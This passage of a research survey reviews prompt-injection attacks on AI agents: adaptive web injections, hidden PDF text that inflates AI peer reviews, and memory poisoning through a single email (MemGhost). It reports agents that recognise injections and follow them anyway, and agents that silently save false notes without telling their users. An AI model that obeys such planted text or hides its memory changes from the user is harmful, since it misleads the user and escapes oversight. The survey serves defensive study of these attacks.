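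They chose 1,024 tasks and allowed up to 64 attempts on each. The first attempt used the original injection. After each failure, one model analysed the agent's behaviour and another rewrote the injection for the next attempt. Software checked whether the attacker's goal had been met. The last column covers only goals that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than just give a wrong answer.

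| Model | Original injection, one attempt | Adapted, up to 64 attempts | Adapted, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
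| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The rates for the original injections, 0.49% to 4.00%, are close to those Khodayari and colleagues found. The injections now on the web therefore seem weak mainly because the people who wrote them have not tested and improved them.

These results do not contradict Anthropic's. In Anthropic's test, attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 9 of 129 scenarios (7%), but that test allowed ten attempts, not 64. The higher overall figure of 30.66% also includes attacks that only changed an answer. Chen and colleagues ran the models in their own sandbox, and their adaptive test did not include Opus 5 or auto mode.

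An attacker who plants text on a public page cannot watch a stranger's agent fail and rewrite the text 64 times. Anthropic makes this point about its own adaptive tests and adds that repeated attempts increase the risk of discovery. But an attacker can practise on their own copy of a browser agent and publish only the version that works. In Chen and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, though the wording differed for each model.

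*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives more direct evidence that attacks transfer, since pages that succeeded against one agent also worked on others. Adaptive attacks through a page's visual content succeeded more than 90% of the time on average against both types of agent interface tested. These averages do not show how well the most resistant model did.

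### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models can detect injections. GPT-6 Astra did best among the general-purpose models, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. A small detector the team trained for this task wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages when it read them as HTML, 5.77% as accessibility trees and 7.40% as Markdown, a simple text format.

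Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates, 1.35%, could cause trouble in everyday use, because users who are interrupted for every alarm would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, as in the Common Crawl sample, a detector with that rate would raise nearly 1,700 false alarms for every real injection. The true ratio could be quite different, because the pages that agents visit are not a random sample of the web.

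Models can also follow injections that they are able to detect. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages in two separate tests, once to look for an injection and once to carry out a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it in the other test. Sonnet 5 both identified and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5.

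The figure for Sonnet 5 is far above the 2.05% success rate of original injections against it in the adaptive test. Different counting methods probably explain much of the gap. Here another model judged whether the agent had followed the injection, while the adaptive test counted a success only if a goal set in advance was met. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same behaviour within single responses. In six of their trials, a model warned that the page contained a malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

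## PDF files: hidden text in papers sent for peer review

The text that software reads from a PDF can differ from the text a person sees. Some researchers have used this difference to hide instructions in manuscripts submitted for peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other researchers to judge a manuscript before deciding whether to accept it. If a reviewer uploads the manuscript to a chatbot and asks for a review, the hidden instructions enter the model's context.

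### Why a person and a model can read different text

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. A command for text contains a string of character codes and specifies a font, size, colour and position. To display the page, a viewer looks up each code's shape in the font and draws it. Objects drawn later can cover those drawn earlier.

Software that extracts text from a PDF reads the character codes, uses their positions on the page to put them in order and usually ignores the rest. It may therefore copy text that is white, too small to see, behind a picture or beyond the edge of the page. A font can also assign misleading shapes to its character codes, so text that looks like a copyright notice to a person can be extracted as an instruction.

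Optical character recognition (OCR) identifies letters in an image of the page, so it should miss text that leaves no visible mark. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, compared OCR with direct text extraction by placing white or tiny text above a paper's title. ChatGPT and the extraction program PyMuPDF read both the white and the tiny text. Mistral OCR, a commercial tool, read both when given the PDF file but neither when given an image of the page.

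Google's Gemini website also read neither. But *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect a hidden word in a PDF, so a single test is not enough to establish how a service reads files.

### Hidden requests for praise

In July 2025, reporters at *Nikkei Asia* found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, manuscripts posted online before peer review. According to The Decoder, the preprints came from 14 universities in eight countries, mostly from computer science departments. A professor at KAIST, in South Korea, called the practice unacceptable and announced that one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University, in Japan, defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI.

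In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 papers with hidden prompts on the preprint server arXiv. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained detailed instructions for the review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. Several papers used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers, but the search would have missed papers whose authors removed the text before posting them.

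Lin rejects the defence that these instructions were traps for lazy reviewers. A genuine trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, whereas all of these asked for praise. The AI conference ICLR now classes hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

Elsevier bans AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools for peer review, often against the rules.

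Researchers have continued to hide instructions in papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) described an instruction that the researcher Nick Brown had found inside a figure in a preprint. The journal version did not contain the instruction. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reported that the publisher Taylor & Francis had retracted a biomechanics paper after its authors confirmed inserting hidden instructions.

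### Whether hidden text changes the review

The instructions found in July 2025 may not have worked. Collu and colleagues put five of them into two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked GPT-4o for reviews. The scores did not change measurably (p = 0.83).

The team's own instructions were more effective. Across 26 rejected papers, the better of two raised GPT-4o's average score from 7.93 to 9.79 out of 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their best result on two papers was a rise from 7.23 to 8.19.

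GPT-4o gave rejected papers an average score of 7.93. When an AI reviewer is this lenient, a favourable instruction has little room to raise the score. Keuper avoided this problem by also testing an unfavourable instruction, using 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR. Keuper added the instruction directly to the extracted text, so the test measured how models respond to such text, not whether hidden text reaches them. The table shows the share of reviews whose scores favoured acceptance. For human reviewers, the share was 43%.

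| Model | No instruction | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The favourable instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate by only six percentage points, but the unfavourable one cut it to zero. Llama and DeepSeek hardly reacted, but this may be because they were bad at following instructions. In 56% and 70% of cases respectively, they also gave scores that the review form did not allow.

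Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another AI conference. They used an altered font to hide a request for a positive review in the papers. The table covers papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 without the request, and shows how many of them received at least 8 with it.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
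| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The results depend on the papers as well as the model, as GPT-4o-mini's show. The percentages also leave out papers that already had high scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8 to begin with, so the hidden request lifted about 8% of all those papers over the line:

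0.133 × 0.626 ≈ 0.083

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden instruction raised ratings by an average of only 0.35 points across 1,441 papers. *SafeReview* (2026) reports an average rise of 1.61 points, ranging from 0.31 for the most resistant reviewer to 4.26 for an older Gemini model.

The design of the reviewing system may matter too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that the hidden instruction only mildly affected one system, AI Reviewer, when a separate model scored its reviews. This may be because the system's final stage never receives the instruction.

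### Medical manuscripts and warnings to the model

Hidden text can also make a model overlook errors. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) gave three older models four versions of a urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws. Hidden praise raised the share of reviews that recommended acceptance from 0% to nearly 100%. The share that found all the flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Asking the models to be strict did not prevent the inflated scores.

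*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 180 medical manuscripts, using Word files instead of PDFs. After each model had recommended acceptance or rejection, the researchers hid an instruction to recommend the opposite. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases, or 84.4%.

In most of these cases, the hidden text asked for rejection, which a dishonest author would not want, because the models had initially accepted the manuscript in 643 cases. In the 77 cases where it asked for acceptance, 58 recommendations changed (75%). The researchers ran each clean review only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

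Telling the models to disregard any recommendations in the manuscript reduced the overall rate only to 76.8%. DeepSeek-V3 detected the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99.4%. Claude Opus 4 detected it in 98.8% and changed its recommendation in 38.9%. Browser agents also failed to resist some of the injections they detected.

### Hidden instructions that detect AI reviews

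Conference organisers have used hidden text to catch reviewers who use language models. In *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed a method in which the organisers hide text in each manuscript instructing models to include a particular phrase in the review. If the phrase appears, a model has probably read the file. In their tests, models included a made-up citation requested by the hidden text in 98.6% of reviews on average. Lin quotes this figure as evidence that hidden instructions work, but it does not measure how often models give undeserved praise.

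The organisers have to choose the phrase at random. If they looked for wording typical of AI, they would repeatedly accuse anyone who happens to write that way.

The machine learning conference ICML used a version of this method in 2026. It had two policies for reviewers: Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. ICML did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submission telling language models to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in their reviews.

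Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. The conference deleted these reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. ICML requires authors to supply reviewers, and it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their designated reviewers had violated the policy.

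Using two phrases greatly reduces the risk of a coincidence. Suppose every human review happens to contain 100 phrases from the list, and ICML checks 80,000 reviews, roughly the total implied by its figures. With one hidden phrase per paper, the expected number of false matches would be

80,000 × 100 / 170,000 ≈ 47

There are about 14.4 billion possible pairs of phrases, and 100 phrases form 4,950 pairs. With two hidden phrases, the expected number is therefore

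80,000 × 4,950 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.03

Staff also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction. A match still does not show how much of the review the model wrote, and Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the reviewers' intentions. The penalty also affected any co-authors of the rejected papers, who may have broken no rule.

The method misses many cases. Most models followed the hidden instruction in over 80% of ICML's trials, but a reviewer could remove the instruction from the file or rewrite the model's answer. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and ICML believes it may have caught only the most careless users.

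### The dispute over these traps

NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because doing so breaches confidentiality. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led ICML's effort, told The Scientist (*A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy*, 2026) that researchers overwhelmingly supported the method because they were tired of reviews copied from AI. The method provides stronger evidence than ordinary AI-text detectors, which are poor at distinguishing a generated review from one that a person wrote and then polished with AI.

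Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objects that the trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. He also said that he rejected one paper because he assumed its authors had inserted the hidden text, then reversed his decision after finding similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the authors, but other reviewers may have penalised authors without reporting the text.

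One of the phrases reviewers found at NeurIPS was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. The organisers refuse to discuss the details, so outsiders cannot calculate the risk of false accusations as they can for ICML.

*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post about ICML, predicts that the following year reviewers will check for hidden text before using a chatbot. It argues that the hidden-text trap does not fix the deeper problems with conference reviewing.

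### Checks on the file and what they miss

Lin recommends that journals look for hidden text by comparing the text extracted from a PDF with the text that OCR recognises in an image of each page. Words that appear only in the extracted text may be hidden. The comparison should reveal white, tiny or covered text and misleading fonts.

The comparison is never exact, because OCR makes mistakes, especially with equations and tables. If OCR misreads 1% of the words in an 8,000-word paper, it produces 80 differences, while a hidden instruction may add only 20 words. So the software must look for whole sentences that are missing from the image, not just count differences. Even then, it will miss an instruction that OCR can read but a person overlooks, such as the faint text in the screenshots that misled the Comet browser.

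Flattening a PDF turns every page into an image, so the model receives only the image or the text that OCR finds in it. This removes fully invisible text without anyone having to detect it. But faint text can survive, and OCR errors may lose information the model needs.

A search for known phrases is simpler and found the July 2025 papers. Collu and colleagues evaded such a search by altering the instructions, which still worked in 79% of trials.

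None of these checks can stop an author from influencing an AI reviewer with visible text. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time and cost about $1 per paper, and the changes were hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. It raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. In Li and colleagues' test, hidden text never raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score to 8. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) therefore treats hidden instructions as a security flaw that developers can patch, and sensitivity to presentation as a fault in AI reviewing itself.

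## Memory entries: false memories planted by one email

A hidden instruction in a manuscript can distort a review, but its effect normally ends with the conversation. But if the assistant has persistent memory, text it reads once can end up in its saved notes and influence conversations long afterward.

### How assistants store memories

Some assistants keep their memories in text files that they load at the start of every session. One is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can read email, check a calendar and run scheduled jobs. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, it has one file for its standing instructions and another for what it has learned about the user. Hermes, a similar agent, copies its saved memory into the system prompt when a session begins. Text in such files is therefore in the model's context no matter what the user asks.

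Other assistants store memories as records in a database and search them the way a RAG system searches documents. Mem0, a popular add-on for agents, does this.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which an agent comes to write a memory:

- Text in the context tells the agent to save something.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model decides that something qualifies.
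- The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent stores a summary of what happened.
- The agent completes a task and saves the steps as a procedure for next time.

An attacker can also use false-fact poisoning, which doesn't need an explicit command. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company.

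### Why one write has a lasting effect

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, expresses the process in two equations. Let M_t be the contents of the memory after session t, τ_t the record of everything that happened in that session, and x_t the user's request. Then

M_t = U(M_(t−1), τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_(t−1), x_t)

where U is whatever the software does to update the memory, ρ is whatever it does to select from it, and c_t here means only the remembered part of the context.

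Suppose an agent reads a malicious email in session 1. The email is part of τ_1, so a note based on it may enter M_1. In session 2 the agent no longer has the email, but ρ can put the note back into the context. It can do so in every later session too, unless an update changes or removes the note. Without memory, an attacker would have to get the payload into the context 100 times to affect 100 sessions. If memory is a file that loads every session, one successful write could be enough. If it is a searchable database, the note would appear only in sessions where the user's request is similar enough to it.

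Once text from a stranger's email is saved to memory, it also looks like something the assistant learned about its user. Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no reliable way to record where a memory came from.

### Earlier attacks and the access they needed

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues made a mock assistant save part of an attack in its notes. Later studies differ mainly in how much access they gave the attacker.

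*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can write directly to part of the memory. The tested agents look up past tasks and use them as examples of how to respond. The researchers added between two and 20 malicious examples to each agent's store. They also computed a trigger, a short phrase that moves the embedding of any request containing it away from ordinary requests and close to the malicious examples. Requests without the trigger still retrieve normal examples, so the attack works like a backdoor without changing any model weights. The attacker needs the embedding model, or a similar one, to compute the trigger, and the trigger must appear in the user's request.

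The tests covered agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. On average, the agents retrieved only malicious examples in 81.2% of trials, and 62.6% of trials ended in the intended harm, such as a collision. The success rate of over 80% in the paper's abstract matches the retrieval rate, not the harm rate.

Also in 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked ChatGPT itself, using malicious web content that the assistant would read rather than direct access to its memory store. The content planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it keep leaking the user's data in later chats. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data out, but that untrusted content could still write to the memory. Dash and colleagues cite Rehberger's 2025 demonstration on Google's Gemini as a real-world example of malicious content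 entering an assistant's memory through the assistant's normal operation.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) showed that an attacker with only an ordinary user's access could poison an agent's memory just by using the agent. Their attack, MINJA, requires that several users share the memory.

In one test, the attacker wants a medical agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks normal questions about A and adds text that steers the agent's reasoning toward B's records. The agent saves each question and its own reasoning as an example for later. The attacker repeats this with less and less added text, until the saved questions look ordinary but the reasoning still leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples and follows them, and the user may receive the wrong prescription.

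Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the malicious reasoning that the agent would save. Victims' later questions triggered that reasoning in 76.8% of cases on average, ranging from 57.0% for mixing up patients to 98.9% for steering a shopping agent to a different product.

According to TechRadar, a January 2026 paper on agents for health records argues that MINJA's figures came from idealised conditions and that researchers have not studied realistic deployments enough. Details of the original experiments support this. The memories started with four records or none, so the agent had few ordinary records to retrieve instead of the malicious ones. In *AgentPoison*, Chen and colleagues had enlarged the same health agent's memory from four records to about 700, because nearly every attack worked against the smaller one. When Dong and colleagues raised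 the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for making the agent mix up patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% in the other two settings they checked, so a fuller memory does not always protect the agent.

The need for a shared memory is a more basic restriction, because many personal assistants keep a separate memory for each user, and an attacker would first have to get into the victim's account. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) consider the attacker models in both *AgentPoison* and MINJA impractical and instead study malicious text that arrives through an agent's tools.

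### A false memory from a single email

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no account on the system, cannot see its replies and can send only one email. The attacker knows the victim's email address and that an agent reads the mail, but not which model the agent runs on, what its memory contains or when it will open the inbox.

The attack, which they call MemGhost, has to meet three conditions:

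1. The agent writes the false note to its memory.
2. Its visible reply does not mention the note, describe the email or warn the user.
3. In a later session, without the email in the context, the agent acts on the note.

A trial counts as a success only if all three hold.

The second condition is easier to meet than it may seem. Agents such as OpenClaw keep their tool use out of the chat, so the user does not see when a file changes, and few people read the memory files. An agent can also check mail in the background on a schedule, and it then often messages the user only when it finds something they asked to hear about.

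### The WhisperBench cases

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called WhisperBench to measure all three conditions. Each of its 108 cases has an inbox of ordinary emails plus one malicious email, a false note that the attacker tries to plant, and a question that the user asks in a later session. The agents fetched the mail from a real mail server in a sealed test environment.

The false notes concern health and safety, money, the accuracy of information, computer security and disruption of work. Some are supposed facts, for example that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle has risen to $10,000. Others are supposed preferences, for example that the user wants no software fixes released during a code freeze without a director's approval. When the user later asks about a critical security patch, the attack succeeds if the agent holds the patch back until a director approves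 it.

Zhang and colleagues first wrote 200 cases. They put each false note directly into OpenClaw's memory, with GPT-5.4 as the model, and kept only the cases in which it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. This removes cases that could never have worked, but it also means that the results describe false notes already known to be effective. If the 92 discarded cases had counted as failures, a success rate of 87.5% on the rest would have become

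0.875 × 108 / 200 ≈ 47%

An attacker can make the same selection by testing notes in advance, so the higher figure is the better guide to attackers who do this and the lower one to those who don't.

### How the emails were generated

The attacker cannot practise on the victim's agent, so Zhang and colleagues built a simulated one with its own mailbox and memory files. A language model wrote emails to send to this agent and revised them after each failure. Another model scored the results on whether the agent had saved the attacker's note in a usable form and whether its reply showed any sign of the attack. A note received full credit if it was saved in a file that loads at every session, and a fifth of that if it was saved in storage that the agent has to search.

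They then trained a small open model on the most successful emails and improved it with reinforcement learning, varying the simulated agent's model, instructions and tasks. They used 52 of the WhisperBench cases for training and kept the other 56 for testing. The finished generator takes a false note it has never seen and writes an email to plant it in one attempt.

### Results by agent, model and mode

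The table shows the results on the 56 test cases. The two Claude Sonnet models ran in an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a toolkit for developers, and the other models ran in OpenClaw. "User present" means the user had just asked the agent to check and summarise the email.

| Model | Background: full attack | User present: note written | User present: reply hides it | User present: full attack |
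|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

The figures in The Hacker News's account, 87.5% for GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for Sonnet 4.6, both come from background mode. They represent 49 and 40 of the 56 cases, and with so few cases, each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The difference between them reflects different agents as well as different models.

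Every model did better with the user present, but for different reasons. Sonnet 4.6 saved the false note in 51.8% of cases, down from 73.2%. MiniMax-M2.5 saved it almost every time, but revealed this to the user by printing its reasoning in the chat. Zhang and colleagues point out that printing reasoning in the chat is a fault in an agent, and that fixing it will also make such attacks harder to notice.

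Training the generator mattered most against the strongest models. Five simpler attacks, which openly told the agent to save the note and keep quiet about it, never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. Against Grok 4.1 Fast in background mode, the plainest of them succeeded in 78.6% of cases, not far below MemGhost's 91.1%. The researchers also tried searching for a new email for each case, using the same scoring but not the trained generator. On a smaller set of 20 cases, this succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-5.4 and never against Sonnet 4.6.

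The agents also differed in how often they acted on saved notes. They saved computer security notes about as readily as other notes but followed them less often, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

The emails also worked on agents that the generator had not trained against. With GPT-5.4 in background mode, the full attack succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. When the researchers replaced the memory files in OpenClaw and Hermes with Mem0, a searchable memory, it succeeded in 85.7% of cases on both. Searchable memory therefore gave little protection in this test. But the later question in each case was designed to depend on the false note, so the search was likely to retrieve it. If a user asked only everyday questions on other subjects, the agent might not retrieve the note for a long time.

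### What happens when the user asks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a more careful user, who told the agent to report what it had checked and what it had done.

| Agent and model | Full attack, ordinary request | Full attack, user asks for a report | Note written, user asks for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |
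| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |

On OpenClaw, one extra sentence from the user cut the hidden attack's successes from 42 cases to one. This is only a partial remedy, because the agent still saved the false note in about two thirds of cases (last column), and the user would have to read the report, understand that the new memory was false and delete it. The user also may not be there to ask if the agent works in the background.

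Automatic checks were less effective. A filter designed to detect malicious instructions missed 91.6% of the emails, and a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still saved the note in 49.1% of cases.

### From the test inbox to a real one

The trials in the paper began with the email already in the inbox, with no spam filter or sender check. They therefore show what an agent does with a malicious email, but not how often one would reach the inbox. Each trial also started with clean memory files, without the notes that build up over months of use. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, did all the scoring in training and judged the final results, so the generator may have learned partly to produce output that this particular model scores highly.

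The paper's first author, Yechao Zhang, told The Hacker News in July 2026 that the team had since tested delivery. It sent the emails from an ordinary Gmail account to another Gmail account connected to OpenClaw. Some went to spam, but in more than half of the cases the agent still saved the false note without telling the user. This result is not in the paper, and it covers only the first two conditions, not whether the agent later acted on the note.

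OpenClaw's developers objected to how the researchers set up the agent. Their security guidance tells users to have a separate agent, without access to memory or files, read untrusted mail and pass on only a summary. Zhang and colleagues did not test this arrangement. The developers also noted that the study left out Claude Opus 4.6, which the team had excluded because of its cost, and pointed to a public challenge in which thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running that model. The Hacker News observes that the challenge tested data theft, so it does not show whether the model would save a false memory. The developers consider prompt injection by itself outside the scope of their security fixes, and MemGhost only makes the agent use its own memory tool, but they are considering controls on what outside content can write to memory.

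### Lower rates in a second benchmark

Dash and colleagues obtained much lower figures for OpenClaw. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 cases with payloads in web pages, emails, files and other material. They ran it with one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and measured how often the agent saved the malicious content and how often a saved memory then affected a later session. They did not require the agent to hide anything.

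| Agent | Content saved | Saved content affects a later session |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% |
| Hermes | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives a success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. These figures differ from MemGhost's, which is unsurprising because the model was different and the payloads didn't come from a trained generator. In many cases the researchers also put the payload straight into the context, labeled as untrusted, which may have made the agents more cautious.

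Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between the two agents to their memory systems. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved memories at every session, while OpenClaw, they say, retrieves memories only when the model searches for them. Zhang and colleagues, however, say OpenClaw loads its main memory files every time. Both descriptions could be correct if they refer to different files, since OpenClaw also keeps dated notes. That would also help explain MemGhost's higher success, because its training rewarded emails that got the note into files that always load.

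MPBench includes false statements with no instruction to save them, such as a document's claim that staff must re-enter their passwords on a certain website to stay connected to the Wi-Fi. OpenClaw saved such statements in 8.3% of cases and Hermes in 64.5%.

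## How long a poisoned memory lasts: the MemoryDojo benchmark

A poisoned note can lead an agent to write more notes like it, so its effect may grow or fade over time. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark by researchers at Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, measures this by tracking a single payload through a long series of tasks. It covers five open-source memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora.

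### One payload in up to 60 sessions

The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 sessions with one task per session. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one of these areas, and in 31 they come from all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed tasks after the agent has stored about 50 ordinary conversations.

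Each session starts with a fresh context, apart from what the memory system retrieves. When the session ends, the software sends a record of it to the memory system. The record leaves out the retrieved memories, so the software does not copy old entries directly into new ones.

The researchers add a payload to one tool result, normally in the first session, and do not intervene again. Each payload has a fixed goal, such as sending $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. They then measure five things:

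- Insertion: after that session, the memory contains the payload, whether word for word, reworded or in part.
- Retrieval: the memory system puts some version of the payload into the context of a later task.
- Persistence: the retrieved version comes from an entry written in the session where the payload arrived.
- Propagation: the retrieved version comes from an entry that the memory system wrote or changed afterwards.
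- Influence: the agent carries out the attacker's goal during a later task.

### Why the memory systems differ

The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the trajectories that stay in one field. The figure before each arrow is for a plain payload, and the figure after it is for an optimised one. Another model had revised the optimised payload over several rounds to suit the memory system being tested, using simulated tasks outside the benchmark.

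| Memory system | Payload stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Goal carried out when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% |
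| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% |

Mem0 stored the plain payload least often, probably because it stores facts that a language model extracts from the session rather than the session itself. The extraction may drop an instruction buried in a tool result.

Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns only the relationships it has extracted between people and things. In one banking trajectory, the stored record contained the payload word for word, yet the facts Graphiti returned did not include it.

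A-MEM saves each session as a note and returns whole notes, which may contain much of the original text. Memora returns facts together with the session records linked to them, so a harmless fact can bring a poisoned record with it. Letta includes a small core memory in every context, so a payload stored there reaches the agent without a search. The systems also return different amounts of text, so the results compare complete systems and cannot isolate the effect of one design choice.

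The last column is the product of the two before it:

P(task affected) = P(payload retrieved) × P(goal carried out | payload retrieved)

For A-MEM with the optimised payload, this gives

0.934 × 0.471 ≈ 0.440

or 44.0% of later tasks. Letta reached a similar total, 46.3%, with less frequent retrieval but a stronger effect when retrieval happened. Optimisation raised Letta's retrieval rate by only seven percentage points, while the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's goal rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

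A test that stopped after the first session would have missed the optimised payload's stronger later effect. In 19.4% of A-MEM trajectories, this payload achieved its goal in the session where it arrived, compared with 25.3% for the plain payload, but it affected twice as many later tasks. Graphiti and Mem0 also showed a weaker immediate effect and a stronger later one.

The attack's success depends on the model as well as the memory system. The researchers tried the payloads optimised for Luna on three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the payload in every later task, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 15.1% of them.

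### How one entry becomes several

Suppose an agent retrieves the payload during a banking task and sends the $10. The software records the transfer with the rest of the session, and the memory system may save it as something the agent normally does. If it does, the payload has propagated, and later searches can find the original entry, the new one or both.

With the optimised payload in A-MEM, 37.2% of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved only the original entry, 13.3% retrieved only newer entries, and 49.6% retrieved both. Deleting the original would therefore have left poison in the context of about 63% of these tasks.

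The researchers suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established practice, so the agent is more likely to follow it. Optimisation did increase both propagation and influence. But greater influence could also cause greater propagation, because the more often an agent follows the payload, the more entries it creates about it.

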